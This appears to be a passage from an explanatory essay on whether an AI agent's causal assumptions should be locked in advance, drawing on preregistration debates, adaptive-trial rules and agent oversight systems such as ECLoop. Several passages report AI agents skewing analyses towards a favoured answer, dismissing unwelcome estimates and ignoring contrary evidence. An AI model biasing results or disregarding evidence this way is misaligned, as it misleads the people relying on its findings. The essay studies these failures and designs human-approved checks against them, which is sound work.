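The second value can't be lower than the first. An agent that observes e can ignore it and take the action it would have chosen anyway, which gives the first value because the probabilities P(s | e) average to P(s). Choosing the best action after each observation must do at least as well, and it does better if the agent might observe something that makes a different action preferable.

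Suppose the discount agent thinks there is a 70% chance that activity is a confounder and a 30% chance that it is a mediator. Sending the discount to everyone raises renewals by 5 points if activity is a confounder and lowers them by 25 points if it is a mediator. The average effect is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −4 points, so without more information the agent should send no discounts, which leaves renewals unchanged.

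Suppose a colleague tries to recall whether the company recorded activity before the offer, and would answer "before" 90% of the time under the confounder graph and 20% of the time under the mediator graph. If the agent sends the discount only when it hears "before", it expects 0.7 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 25 = 1.65 points. If the colleague's memory were worse, with rates of 60% and 40%, following the answer would give an expected −0.9 points. An ideal reasoner would then ignore the answer, send nothing and still get 0, so the poor information would not leave it worse off.

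Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, notes that the theorem's original proofs assume an agent that becomes certain of what it observes and updates by conditionalization, replacing P(s) with P(s | e). Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence. The theorem also requires that the information be free and that looking at it not change anything the payoff depends on.

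A lock is therefore justified only if the agent reasons badly, its aims conflict with the company's, or someone is trying to manipulate it. A biased agent doesn't update by conditionalization, because it adopts whichever graph suits it. An agent rewarded for sending offers may update perfectly, but the theorem then guarantees gains by the agent's standards, not the company's. A manipulator can exploit an agent that takes claims at face value, and may produce misleading claims only because it knows the agent will read them. In *The Benefits of Preregistration and Registered Reports*, Lakens (2025) similarly concedes that preregistration makes a study neither better nor worse if the researchers are perfectly honest.

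Honest agents face a complication. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, which are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Suppose an agent is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails, so it is worth $1 on average. The agent also has no idea how likely a rival is to cut its prices, so it treats any probability from 0 to 1 as possible. Someone then tells the agent whether the two events match, where a match is either heads and a price cut, or tails and no price cut.

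If they match, heads is as likely as a price cut, and if they don't, heads is as likely as no price cut. Either way, the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1, so a cautious agent that judges bets by their worst case will refuse the bet. The agent can foresee that free information will make it give up a bet it considers worth $1. An agent that can't assign probabilities to its causal graphs could face the same problem, although this may be a better reason to doubt the worst-case rule than to avoid information.

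### How likely must bias be before a lock pays?

Information usually costs something. The company could find out which graph is right by sending the discount to a randomly chosen tenth of its customers. With 1,000 customers, the effects predicted by the two graphs differ so much that the trial would point to the wrong one only about once in 500 times, so it is reasonable to treat its result as correct.

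The table compares three agents that all start by estimating a 70% chance that the discount helps. The lock here is strict and also rules out the trial.

| Agent | What it does | Average change in renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and locked to these odds | Sends nothing | 0 |
| Biased and free | Picks the favourable graph and sends to everyone | −4 points |
| Honest and free | Tries a tenth of customers, then sends to the rest only if the discount helps | +2.75 points |

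The honest free agent gets the full 5 points if the discount helps. If the discount does harm, only a tenth of customers receive it. The agent's expected gain is therefore 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 25 = 2.75 points.

The company doesn't know whether its agent is biased. If b is the chance that it is, leaving the agent free is worth 2.75 × (1 − b) − 4b, or 2.75 − 6.75b, on average. Locking it is worth 0 either way, so the lock is better when b exceeds 2.75/6.75, or about 41%.

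That threshold changes a great deal with the chance that the discount helps.

| Chance that the discount helps | Honest free agent | Biased free agent | Locked agent | Lock pays if the chance of bias exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.25 | −10 | 0 | 11% |
| 60% | +2 | −7 | 0 | 22% |
| 70% | +2.75 | −4 | 0 | 41% |
| 80% | +3.5 | −1 | 0 | 78% |
| 90% | +4.25 | +2 | +2 | Never |

A lock is most useful when the action the agent is biased towards would probably do harm. Once the chance that the discount helps passes 83%, the locked agent sends it to everyone, as the biased agent would, so the lock prevents the trial without protecting against anything. The figures also depend on sending nothing being harmless here. An agent in charge of a failing machine would have no such safe option, and locking it to uncertain assumptions could do serious damage.

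Nobody has measured the chance of bias for causal graphs. As a rough guide, in the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, telling Claude Code it held a belief raised its rate of supportive verdicts by 15 percentage points, and telling it to select support raised the rate by 80. If those increases carried over, a lock at 70% odds would be worthwhile only for the agent told to find support, and removing that instruction would have fewer drawbacks. The 15-point figure is uncertain and may be higher for agents that can keep looking at results.

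The comparison also assumes that the locked agent wrote down its odds honestly. Suppose it instead locks the confounder graph as true because that graph is the more likely one, with a 70% chance of being right. It then calculates a gain of 5 points and sends the discount to everyone. On average it gets −4, the same as the biased agent. An honest agent can therefore lose the lock's entire benefit by treating a 70% chance as certainty.

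### Agents that settle too early

Language models seem prone to this kind of rounding. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents search nine-room floor plans for a coin without knowing how the rooms connected. Some agents received accurate statistics about the layouts, for example that one room lay west of another 83% of the time. "Aggressive" agents assumed the missing connections and planned a full route to the coin, changing it only when a move failed. "Conservative" agents relied only on connections they had observed.

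Both kinds of agent found the coin about equally often. Aggressive agents given the statistics needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model, but they made more failed moves. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and failed far more often. Huang and colleagues also looked at agents that write their assumptions into a formal description, which a separate program then uses to plan. These agents treated the statistics they received almost as facts.

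The format may be partly responsible, because a connection in the description is either present or absent, with no way to write "83%". The arrows in a causal graph have the same limitation. An agent that locks one graph has to discard its uncertainty, but it could keep it by locking a probability for each of several graphs.

A wrong assumption did these agents little harm, because a failed move left them where they were and they could plan again. Huang and colleagues recommend committing to assumptions when the background information is reliable and failures are easy to recover from, but not when failures are harmful or irreversible. For example, customers who leave because of a discount may not come back. The experiment used only accurate statistics, so it did not measure what happens when an agent commits to false ones.

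When agents do research on the web, their commitments often turn out to be wrong. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tracked the conclusions that a research agent accepted while it was still searching. Evidence the agent collected later in the same run invalidated 31.7% of them. The agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

The agent's starting belief made a large difference. Later evidence invalidated 24.0% of the agent's conclusions when it began with the most plausible of five competing beliefs, and 46.4% when it began with the least plausible. On one set of tasks, 17.5% of the expected findings appeared in the final report after the best start, compared with 12.9% after the worst.

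An agent that is 70% sure of each conclusion should expect to be wrong about 30% of the time, so a rate of 31.7% does not prove that it committed too soon. The rate could also understate the agent's mistakes, because it counts only those that its later searches exposed. An agent that stopped looking for contrary evidence after reaching a conclusion would have a low rate even if it was often wrong.

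One comparison in the study comes closer to measuring the harm from being unable to retract conclusions. Abaskohi and colleagues let the agent accept every conclusion as before, but withdrew any that later evidence overturned, along with the plans and drafts that depended on it. The share of expected findings in its reports rose from 16.2% to 17.8%. A permanent lock on the agent's conclusions would have prevented this modest gain.

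*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, published in June 2026, also measured how consistently agents behaved when told to settle on a strategy. The instruction included the words "Do not change strategies or start over". Each agent answered 100 questions ten times. The number of steps varied 28% less between runs of the same question with the instruction than with filler text, but accuracy did not improve.

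The paper warns against general use of such a prompt because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. The results give this some support. The four questions that the standard agent consistently answered wrong all stayed consistently wrong under the instruction, and accuracy tended to fall slightly on the questions where the runs became most alike. But four questions are very few, and 88 of the 89 questions that the standard agent consistently answered correctly stayed consistently correct. The experiments did not show an agent rejecting a correction it would otherwise have accepted, which is the harm the paper warns about.

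The consistency could mislead a company. Without the instruction, the model's internal states were about as similar across runs on questions it confidently got wrong as on questions it usually got right. A company that ran its discount agent ten times and got the same causal graph each time would know that the agent's view was stable, but not whether it was correct.

### What rigid plans cost scientists

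Scientists have debated the same drawbacks for longer. In *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, Olken (2015) points out that economists often choose each question based on the answer to the last one. If a paper has ten follow-up tables, each of which can be positive, zero or negative, a complete plan would have to cover 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities. Olken also examined 18 recent field experiments. The median experiment had three treatments and four main outcomes, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible combinations of results before any follow-up questions.

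These totals overstate the work, because one rule can cover many cases. For instance, researchers might plan to examine subgroups only if the main effect is positive. The discount decision needs only two graphs and a threshold, so its plan could fit in a few lines. An agent that ran all of a company's marketing would need a plan far more like an economist's.

Rules don't help with events that nobody imagined. Olken gives the example of a study of scholarships in Kenya. Lightning hit a school, some people in the community blamed the organisation running the programme, and several schools withdrew. The researchers had a good reason to analyse the remaining schools separately, but they could hardly have included lightning in their plan. Similarly, the discount agent might find that a rival had cut its prices just as the offers went out, which neither of its graphs allows for. If the agent had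 divided all its belief between those two graphs, no evidence could move any of it to a third. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the agent has listed every possible state of the world.

*In Praise of Moderation* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) is more concerned about the work that planning displaces. Field experiments often have to start within a short window. Researchers who spend it writing out every contingency have less time to test survey questions or check the randomisation, and may be unable to fix either later. Banerjee and colleagues argue, from long experience as researchers and editors, that the demand for detailed plans leads researchers to simplify some experiments and abandon others, but they do not count the experiments lost.

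Defenders of preregistration accept that planning takes effort. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019) reply that preregistration takes practice but makes findings more credible by reducing flexibility that researchers fail to notice. Effort is a weaker objection for an AI agent, which can write out hundreds of contingencies in minutes. But someone still has to check them, and a convenient assumption can be harder to spot in a long plan.

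Banerjee and colleagues still recommend a short plan that records the researchers' initial intentions without binding them. They think more detail is worthwhile when someone involved has a stake in the result, when subgroups are important, or when researchers could measure the same outcome in several ways. The first and last of these conditions will often hold for a company's agent. The firm selling the discount software has a stake in the answer, and "active customer" has many possible definitions.

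The other common complaint is that plans suppress discoveries. Olken quotes a joke by the economist William Easterly, in which Columbus registers a plan to test whether sailing west reaches the Indies. Columbus finds America, but the evaluators are not allowed to count outcomes missing from the plan, so they conclude that sailing west does not work and the funding ends.

The usual reply is that researchers with a plan can still report a surprise, as long as they label it exploratory so that readers know to wait for a test on new data. Olken answers that in economics this test is seldom run. The US National Science Foundation's entire budget for social and economic sciences was about $100 million a year, so the exploratory result is often all that anyone will ever have. If journals heavily discount such results, knowledge is lost.

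Olken's objection is weaker for agents that make the same decision repeatedly. The discount agent sees new renewals every month, so it can test a surprising pattern soon after noticing it. For a decision a company makes only once, such as whether to buy a competitor, new data will not arrive in time to help, and the objection applies in full. Strict standards can also make an agent miss effects it was looking for, as when one added sentence cut GPT-6.1 Sol's detection of real predictors from 59% to 6%.

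Olken thinks the right amount of planning depends on how common data mining is, the same reasoning that produced the 41% threshold. An earlier study of three leading economics journals estimated that 10–20% of their significant results should not have been significant. Olken supposes that 15% of results with a p-value of 0.05 should have had a p-value of 0.20. The average p-value is then 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.0725, so a nominal 5% risk of a false positive becomes about 7%. Olken doubts that removing this excess would justify losing many unplanned findings.

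That estimate is far below the 60.7% in Simmons and colleagues' simulation, which showed how much bias a researcher could introduce, not how much economists usually did. Neither figure is much use for predicting the behaviour of an AI agent, which can change with one sentence in its prompt. The company would need to estimate the chance of bias for its own agent and instructions.

### Does planning improve a bad theory?

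Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that what a statistical test can show depends on how well the statistical model matches the underlying theory. If the match is weak, writing the test down in advance helps little. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories.

This objection is hard to answer for an agent choosing a causal graph. If activity is a mediator and the agent has locked a graph that treats it as a confounder, its estimate is wrong by 30 points no matter when it wrote the graph down. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues observe in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (2020) that psychologists have begun to realise they may not be ready to test hypotheses. An agent with no good reason for the arrows in its graph is in a similar position, so a lock would only preserve its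 guess.

BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, agrees that a weak theory remains weak however openly researchers test it, but disputes that a strong theory makes preregistration unnecessary. Even a strong theory is unlikely to determine how to construct the outcome or handle outliers and missing data. A well-meaning researcher can still make those choices based on the results, and so can an agent that has locked only its causal graph.

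The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Szollosi and colleagues titled their original draft "Preregistration is redundant, at best". Donkin and Szollosi later explained in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that they had meant only that preregistration does not show that the science is good. BETA had said much the same. A company could apply this by not treating a lock as evidence that the agent's assumptions are sound.

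Planning may still improve theories indirectly. Lakens cites a survey in which researchers said that preregistering had made them think through their analysis plans more carefully and had somewhat improved their hypotheses, though these are their own impressions. A speaker at SIPS (2025), a conference on improving psychological science, argued that preregistration can help strong theories gain recognition because everyone values a correct prediction.

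The discount agent's two graphs make such predictions, since they imply different renewal rates if the company assigns the discount by lottery. An agent that had written down its graph beforehand could not later pretend to have expected the other result. But this helps only if someone runs the lottery, and the strict lock in the break-even calculation rules that out. The lock therefore also removes the best chance of discovering that the graph is wrong.

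A lock that allowed exceptions would do less harm when the assumptions are wrong, but it would also protect less. Lakens accepts that departing from a plan can improve a study, but says that researchers who do so give up guaranteed control of errors for a subjective judgement that the new analysis is more valid. Rubin (2024) argues that allowing researchers to deviate makes the test less able to expose a false claim, by an unknown amount.

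If the company's database showed that staff had recorded activity after the offer, nearly everyone would want the discount agent to drop the graph that treats activity as a confounder. But a rule that allowed changes for any good reason would also let a biased agent change its graph. The agent that rejected an unwelcome estimate about immigration gave a good reason, but the agent that liked the estimate never looked for a reason to reject it.

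## How can an agent commit in advance and still learn?

A company can decide in advance what counts as a good reason to change an assumption, instead of judging each reason when the agent offers it. The same conditions then apply to favorable and unfavorable results. Researchers and regulators do this in several ways, which differ in what they fix in advance and who decides when it may change.

### Fixing the rule for changing

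Medical researchers fix such rules in adaptive trials. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published for comment, defines an adaptive trial as one whose protocol sets out in advance how interim results may change the trial. For example, researchers may test two doses, look at the results partway through, and continue with the better one. The protocol has to state when they will look at the results, which changes are possible, the rule they expect to follow and how they will analyse the final data. The guideline does not cover unplanned changes, even those that an independent monitoring committee proposes after unexpected results.

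Looking at early results can raise the false-positive rate even when the looks are planned. According to the draft, the rate can more than double if researchers change the number of patients because of the effect they have seen so far and then use an ordinary test. Repeated looks also raise it. A researcher who applies a 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, will report an effect 19% of the time when there is none.

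Adaptive trials need methods that allow for changes made partway through. One standard method calculates separate p-values for patients who joined before and after the change, then combines them using a formula fixed at the start. The later p-value is valid whatever prompted the change, because it uses only new data. The batch-by-batch lock from He and colleagues works for the same reason.

Researchers don't have to rigidly follow the rule they expected to use. Suppose they planned to keep the more effective dose, but the two doses work about equally well and the higher one has a safety problem. The FDA draft generally recommends methods that stay valid if researchers depart from the rule in a case like this. With these methods, researchers keep the formula for combining evidence fixed but can use their judgement about which dose to continue.

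The draft comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators and endorsed it for consultation in June 2025. It was apparently still a draft a year later, since Eglovitch's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026) reports no adoption of E20 at the ICH's June meeting. It is unclear whether the ICH's November meeting changed E20's status. Some of those consulted pointed out that many of the draft's demands apply equally to trials that never change, according to RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20*. The same could be said of agents, because a causal graph that an agent can never revise needs at least as much justification as one it can.

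The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new approval for each significant update to its software. Since 2022, American law has allowed it to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

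For instance, a company whose software reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the update only if it misses no more tumours than the current version. Under a similar plan, the discount agent could update its estimates of renewal rates every month but would need approval before adding or removing an arrow in its causal graph.

### Letting evidence build up

An adaptive trial has a few planned looks at the data, but an agent may want to choose each test after seeing the last result. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes POPPER, a system that does this. One agent proposes a test that could count against a hypothesis, taking into account which tests have already run or failed to run. A checker discards the proposal if it isn't relevant enough to the hypothesis. Otherwise, another agent runs the test. The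 cycle repeats until the evidence is strong enough or the system reaches its maximum number of tests.

POPPER accumulates evidence using e-values. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. Large e-values are therefore evidence of an effect. A standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

e = 1 / (2√p)

Three tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 give e-values of 5, 2.5 and 1.67, whose product is about 20.8. If there is no effect, the running product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an agent that waits for it to reach 20 before claiming an effect keeps its false-positive rate to 5% however many tests it runs. The drawback is that, with this conversion, a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 by itself.

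The guarantee holds only if each e-value would average at most 1 given everything the agent has already seen. This is easy to ensure with fresh data. But if the agent keeps testing the same records, it may be able to predict from earlier results which test will give a high e-value.

The discount agent could use e-values to compare its two graphs if the company assigned the discount by lottery. After each customer's decision, the agent would multiply the e-value by the decision's probability under the confounder graph divided by its probability under the mediator graph.

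| | Customer renews | Customer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| With the discount | × 1.3 | × 0.7 |
| Without the discount | × 0.8 | × 1.6 |

For example, the confounder graph predicts that 65% of customers with the discount will renew and the mediator graph predicts 50%, so each of these customers who renews multiplies the running product by 65/50, or 1.3. If half the customers in the lottery get the discount and the confounder graph is right, the running product reaches 20 after about 60 customers on average. The company can check it every day without raising the risk of error.

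However, this calculation assumes that one of the two graphs is right about renewal rates. If a rival cut its prices during the lottery, more customers without the discount would leave, and each of them would count as evidence for the confounder graph. The difference in renewal rates between the two randomised groups is a safer measure, because the price cut would affect both.

The old records fit both graphs equally well, so they could not replace the lottery. POPPER's checker also has to judge whether a test is relevant to the hypothesis, and that judgement can depend on a causal assumption.

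### Keeping several graphs

An agent that can't tell which graph is right could commit to using all of them. *CAUSALGUARD* (2026) does this by using a language model to estimate how likely each arrow is. The system samples graphs from those probabilities, removes arrows that the data don't support, and weights each remaining graph by how well it fits the data and how plausible the language model rated it. It then estimates the treatment's effect under each graph and averages the estimates using the weights. Finally, it uses data it had set aside to calibrate the width of the resulting interval.

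On a benchmark about a programme for premature infants, where the true effects are known, the interval contained the true effect 99.9% of the time, against a target of 90%. Its average width was 10.9, against about 18 for two other methods calibrated in the same way. On a benchmark about proteins, it was wider than both of the others (4.3 against about 2.5).

Keeping several graphs may not have caused the improvement. On the infant benchmark, methods that searched for a single graph did as well as *CAUSALGUARD* once they used the same calibration. The statistical guarantee also covers only the weighted average, which approaches the true effect only under further assumptions, including that the weight concentrates on graphs that adjust for the right variables.

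The discount agent would have this limitation. Its two graphs fit the data equally well, so their weights would depend on the probabilities the language model assigned them at the start. With weights of 70% and 30%, the average effect is −4 points, although the discount either adds 5 points or subtracts 25. The average is the right number for deciding whether to send the discount to everyone, but it doesn't show how much the company could gain by finding out which graph is true.

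The system also normally assumes that every recorded variable came before the treatment unless someone labels it otherwise, so without a label on activity, it would never consider the mediator graph. One experiment showed how much such labels matter by including a variable that both the treatment and the outcome had affected. A method forced to adjust for that variable had three times the error of *CAUSALGUARD*, which had a label marking the variable for exclusion.

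A multiverse analysis varies more than the causal graph. Analysts run every combination of defensible choices and report all the results. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and a reader who saw only one team's report would not have known how much the results varied.

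Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad criticised most multiverse analyses for not justifying the alternatives they include, and warned that such analyses can become analytic "black holes". A multiverse would make adjusting for activity and not adjusting for it look equally good, although only one can give the total effect. Lists of choices can also be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues point out that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents did not fit the categories fixed in advance.

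Their own system works out the list from the agents' code and reports. It shows reviewers which choices varied but not how any of them would change the result, so they can't favour the option that gives the answer they want. Blind analysis in physics has the same purpose.

A company can also use a multiverse to check an analysis that an agent has already chosen. Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among other acceptable analyses of the same data:

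m(t₀) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

Here t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an acceptable analysis picked at random. An m-value compares the reported result with those of other analyses of the same data, while a p-value compares it with what the same analysis might find in new data. Miao and colleagues estimated the m-value by having agents with opposing and neutral beliefs run thousands of analyses, at a total cost of about $100 for the immigration question.

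One human team had reported a strongly negative effect of immigration, with a z-statistic of −12.2. Such a result would almost never occur if there were no effect, but only about 3% of the agents' analyses were as extreme, giving it an m-value of 0.03. Of the human teams' statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. Another possible reason is that people used methods the agents seldom tried. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that did not appear in the agents' analyses. An m-value can show that a result is unusual, but not that it is wrong. If most agents adjusted for activity out of habit, an agent that correctly treated it as a mediator could get a very low m-value.

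### Waiting for named evidence

Another option is to delay commitment until the agent has looked at certain evidence. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ECLoop that does this. Coding agents often change a function before checking what else depends on it. ECLoop uses a language model to list what an agent should inspect before it makes each kind of change. Ordinary code then reads the agent's log and blocks an edit until the agent has inspected everything required for it, so the agent can't pass the check just by saying that it has looked.

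Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on 500 real software problems, using two language models in two agent programs.

| Agent program and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% |

Agents that waited used 1–12% fewer tokens, apparently because they wasted less effort on bad edits. By contrast, asking an agent to review and revise its finished work slightly lowered its success rate.

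Enforcement seems to have mattered. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the full system solved 68. When the agent still received the list but could edit whenever it liked, it solved 58. It also solved 58 when a plain-language summary replaced the structured list.

ECLoop holds an edit for the same target at most three times, then lets it through and records which evidence was missing. Xu and colleagues say that this release caused the few failures on problems that mini-swe-agent had solved without ECLoop. A coding agent can undo a bad edit, so the release may be a reasonable way to keep it from getting stuck. A company might instead want a discount agent to refer the decision to a person after the third attempt.

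The list of required evidence applies regardless of which result the agent favors. When two agents saw nearly the same negative estimate about immigration, only the one that favored a different result responded by raising differences between countries. A rule like ECLoop's could have required both to check for such differences before interpreting any estimate. The rule can only ensure that the agent looks at the evidence, and a biased agent may still misread it. The same language model also writes the list and does the work, so it can miss something when writing the list and miss it again when doing the work.

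### Amending in the open

No list covers everything, so a company also needs a way to handle surprises. The simplest is to allow any amendment as long as the agent dates it, explains it and leaves the original in place. The medical trials that switched outcomes without disclosing it show why the original has to stay visible. The agent should also record what it had seen by the time it made the amendment, because a change to the graph is much more credible if it was made before anyone opened the renewal records than if it was made afterwards.

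An amendment made after seeing results should then face new data, as *CONFIRM* requires.

In May 2026, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues proposed a public version of such a record in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. AI scientists would have to register each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. An agent's software could register hypotheses automatically, so skipping this step would have to be deliberate. The repository would also preserve failed ideas, which journals seldom publish and which could help train later systems.

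Registering a hypothesis takes an agent so little effort that it could register every possible one and later cite the one that came true. The repository would therefore have to show everything an agent had registered on a question. An agent could honestly register both discount graphs, but only if it also recorded the odds it gave each one and the result that would make it drop each one.

An agent that is free to revise its beliefs may still not do so. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. They suggest that agents record their hypotheses and the probability of each, and update the record after every experiment. A rule for when an agent must change its mind could therefore help it learn, as well as limit the changes it makes for convenience.

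### A protocol for the discount agent

These designs give the final decision to different people or programs.

| Design | What stays fixed | What may change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive trial | How to combine the evidence | Dose, number of patients, when to stop | The trial's sponsor, often advised by an independent committee |
| Change control plan | The permitted updates and their tests | The software, within those limits | The manufacturer, once the FDA has authorised the plan |
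| POPPER | The strength of evidence required | The next test | The agent |
| *CAUSALGUARD* | The formula for weighting graphs | The weights | The data and the language model's first guesses |
| ECLoop | The evidence to inspect | The edit | The agent, once code has checked its log |
| Open amendments | The original record | Anything, with a dated reason | Whoever the company names |

A company that suspects its agent of favouring discounts should not let the agent choose the graph. The company could have the agent write the following protocol, and have a person approve it, before the agent sees any new renewals.

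1. The graphs: activity is either a confounder, with a probability of 70%, or a mediator, with a probability of 30%.
2. The observation that would separate them: in a lottery, the confounder graph predicts that 65% of customers will renew with the discount and 60% without it. The mediator graph predicts 50% and 75%.
3. The trial: a computer picks 100 of the 1,000 customers at random and sends them the discount. All 100 count in the result, whether or not they open the email.
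4. Reading the result: if the renewal rate with the discount is less than 5 points below the rate without it, or higher, the company adopts the confounder graph. If it is more than 15 points below, the company adopts the mediator graph. Anything in between leaves the question open.
5. The decision: the company sends the discount to the remaining customers only if the adopted graph predicts a gain of at least 3 points.
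6. What reopens the assumptions: a result in the middle range, a renewal rate without the discount more than 5 points from the adopted graph's prediction, or a database log that shows when staff recorded activity. The agent's reasons for disliking a result do not count, and nor do a supplier's claims.
7. Approval: a manager whose pay does not depend on discounts approves the protocol and any amendment. The agent cannot send offers outside the trial until the manager confirms the result.

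The 3-point threshold applies to the graph's prediction because the trial's own estimate is too noisy to compare with it. With 100 discounted customers, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so a discount that truly added 5 points would appear to add less than 3 about a third of the time. The trial is much better at distinguishing +5 from −25. If one of the two graphs is right, the company can expect to adopt the wrong one less than once in 10,000 trials and get an unclear result 2–3% of the time.

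This reliability depends on one of the two graphs being right. If the discount had no effect, the company would usually adopt the confounder graph and send useless offers. To catch this, the company could withhold the discount from a random tenth of customers at later renewals. With 1,000 customers per round of renewals, it would need about eight rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

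The protocol keeps the value of experimenting. If p is the probability that the discount helps, and a harmful discount reaches only a tenth of customers, the expected gain, leaving aside unclear results, is

5p − 2.5(1 − p) = 7.5p − 2.5

At 70% this is 2.75 points, the same as for an honest agent that was free to experiment. A biased agent now gets the same result, because the lottery chooses the graph, so the company no longer has to estimate whether the chance of bias is above 41%.

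The agent could still exaggerate its odds. The trial is worth running only if p is above one third, so an agent that claimed 70% when the evidence supported 10% could get an unjustified trial approved. But the trial limits the damage to 2.5 points, whereas sending a harmful discount to everyone would lose 25.

In practice the gain would be slightly smaller, because the calculation assumes that the 900 customers in the comparison group can still get the discount after the trial, and a customer whose renewal date has passed can't. If the company instead used 100 customers for comparison and made the other 800 wait for the result, the expected gain would be 2.4 points, and about 7% of trials would give unclear results.

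Researchers have tested some parts of this protocol separately. Medicine has long used randomised trials with fixed decision rules, and ECLoop shows that holding back an action until an agent has inspected named evidence can improve its work, at least in coding. The rules for reopening a causal graph, the manager's approval and the public register of hypotheses are only proposals for AI agents. Nobody seems to have tested the whole protocol on an agent with a reason to prefer one of the graphs.
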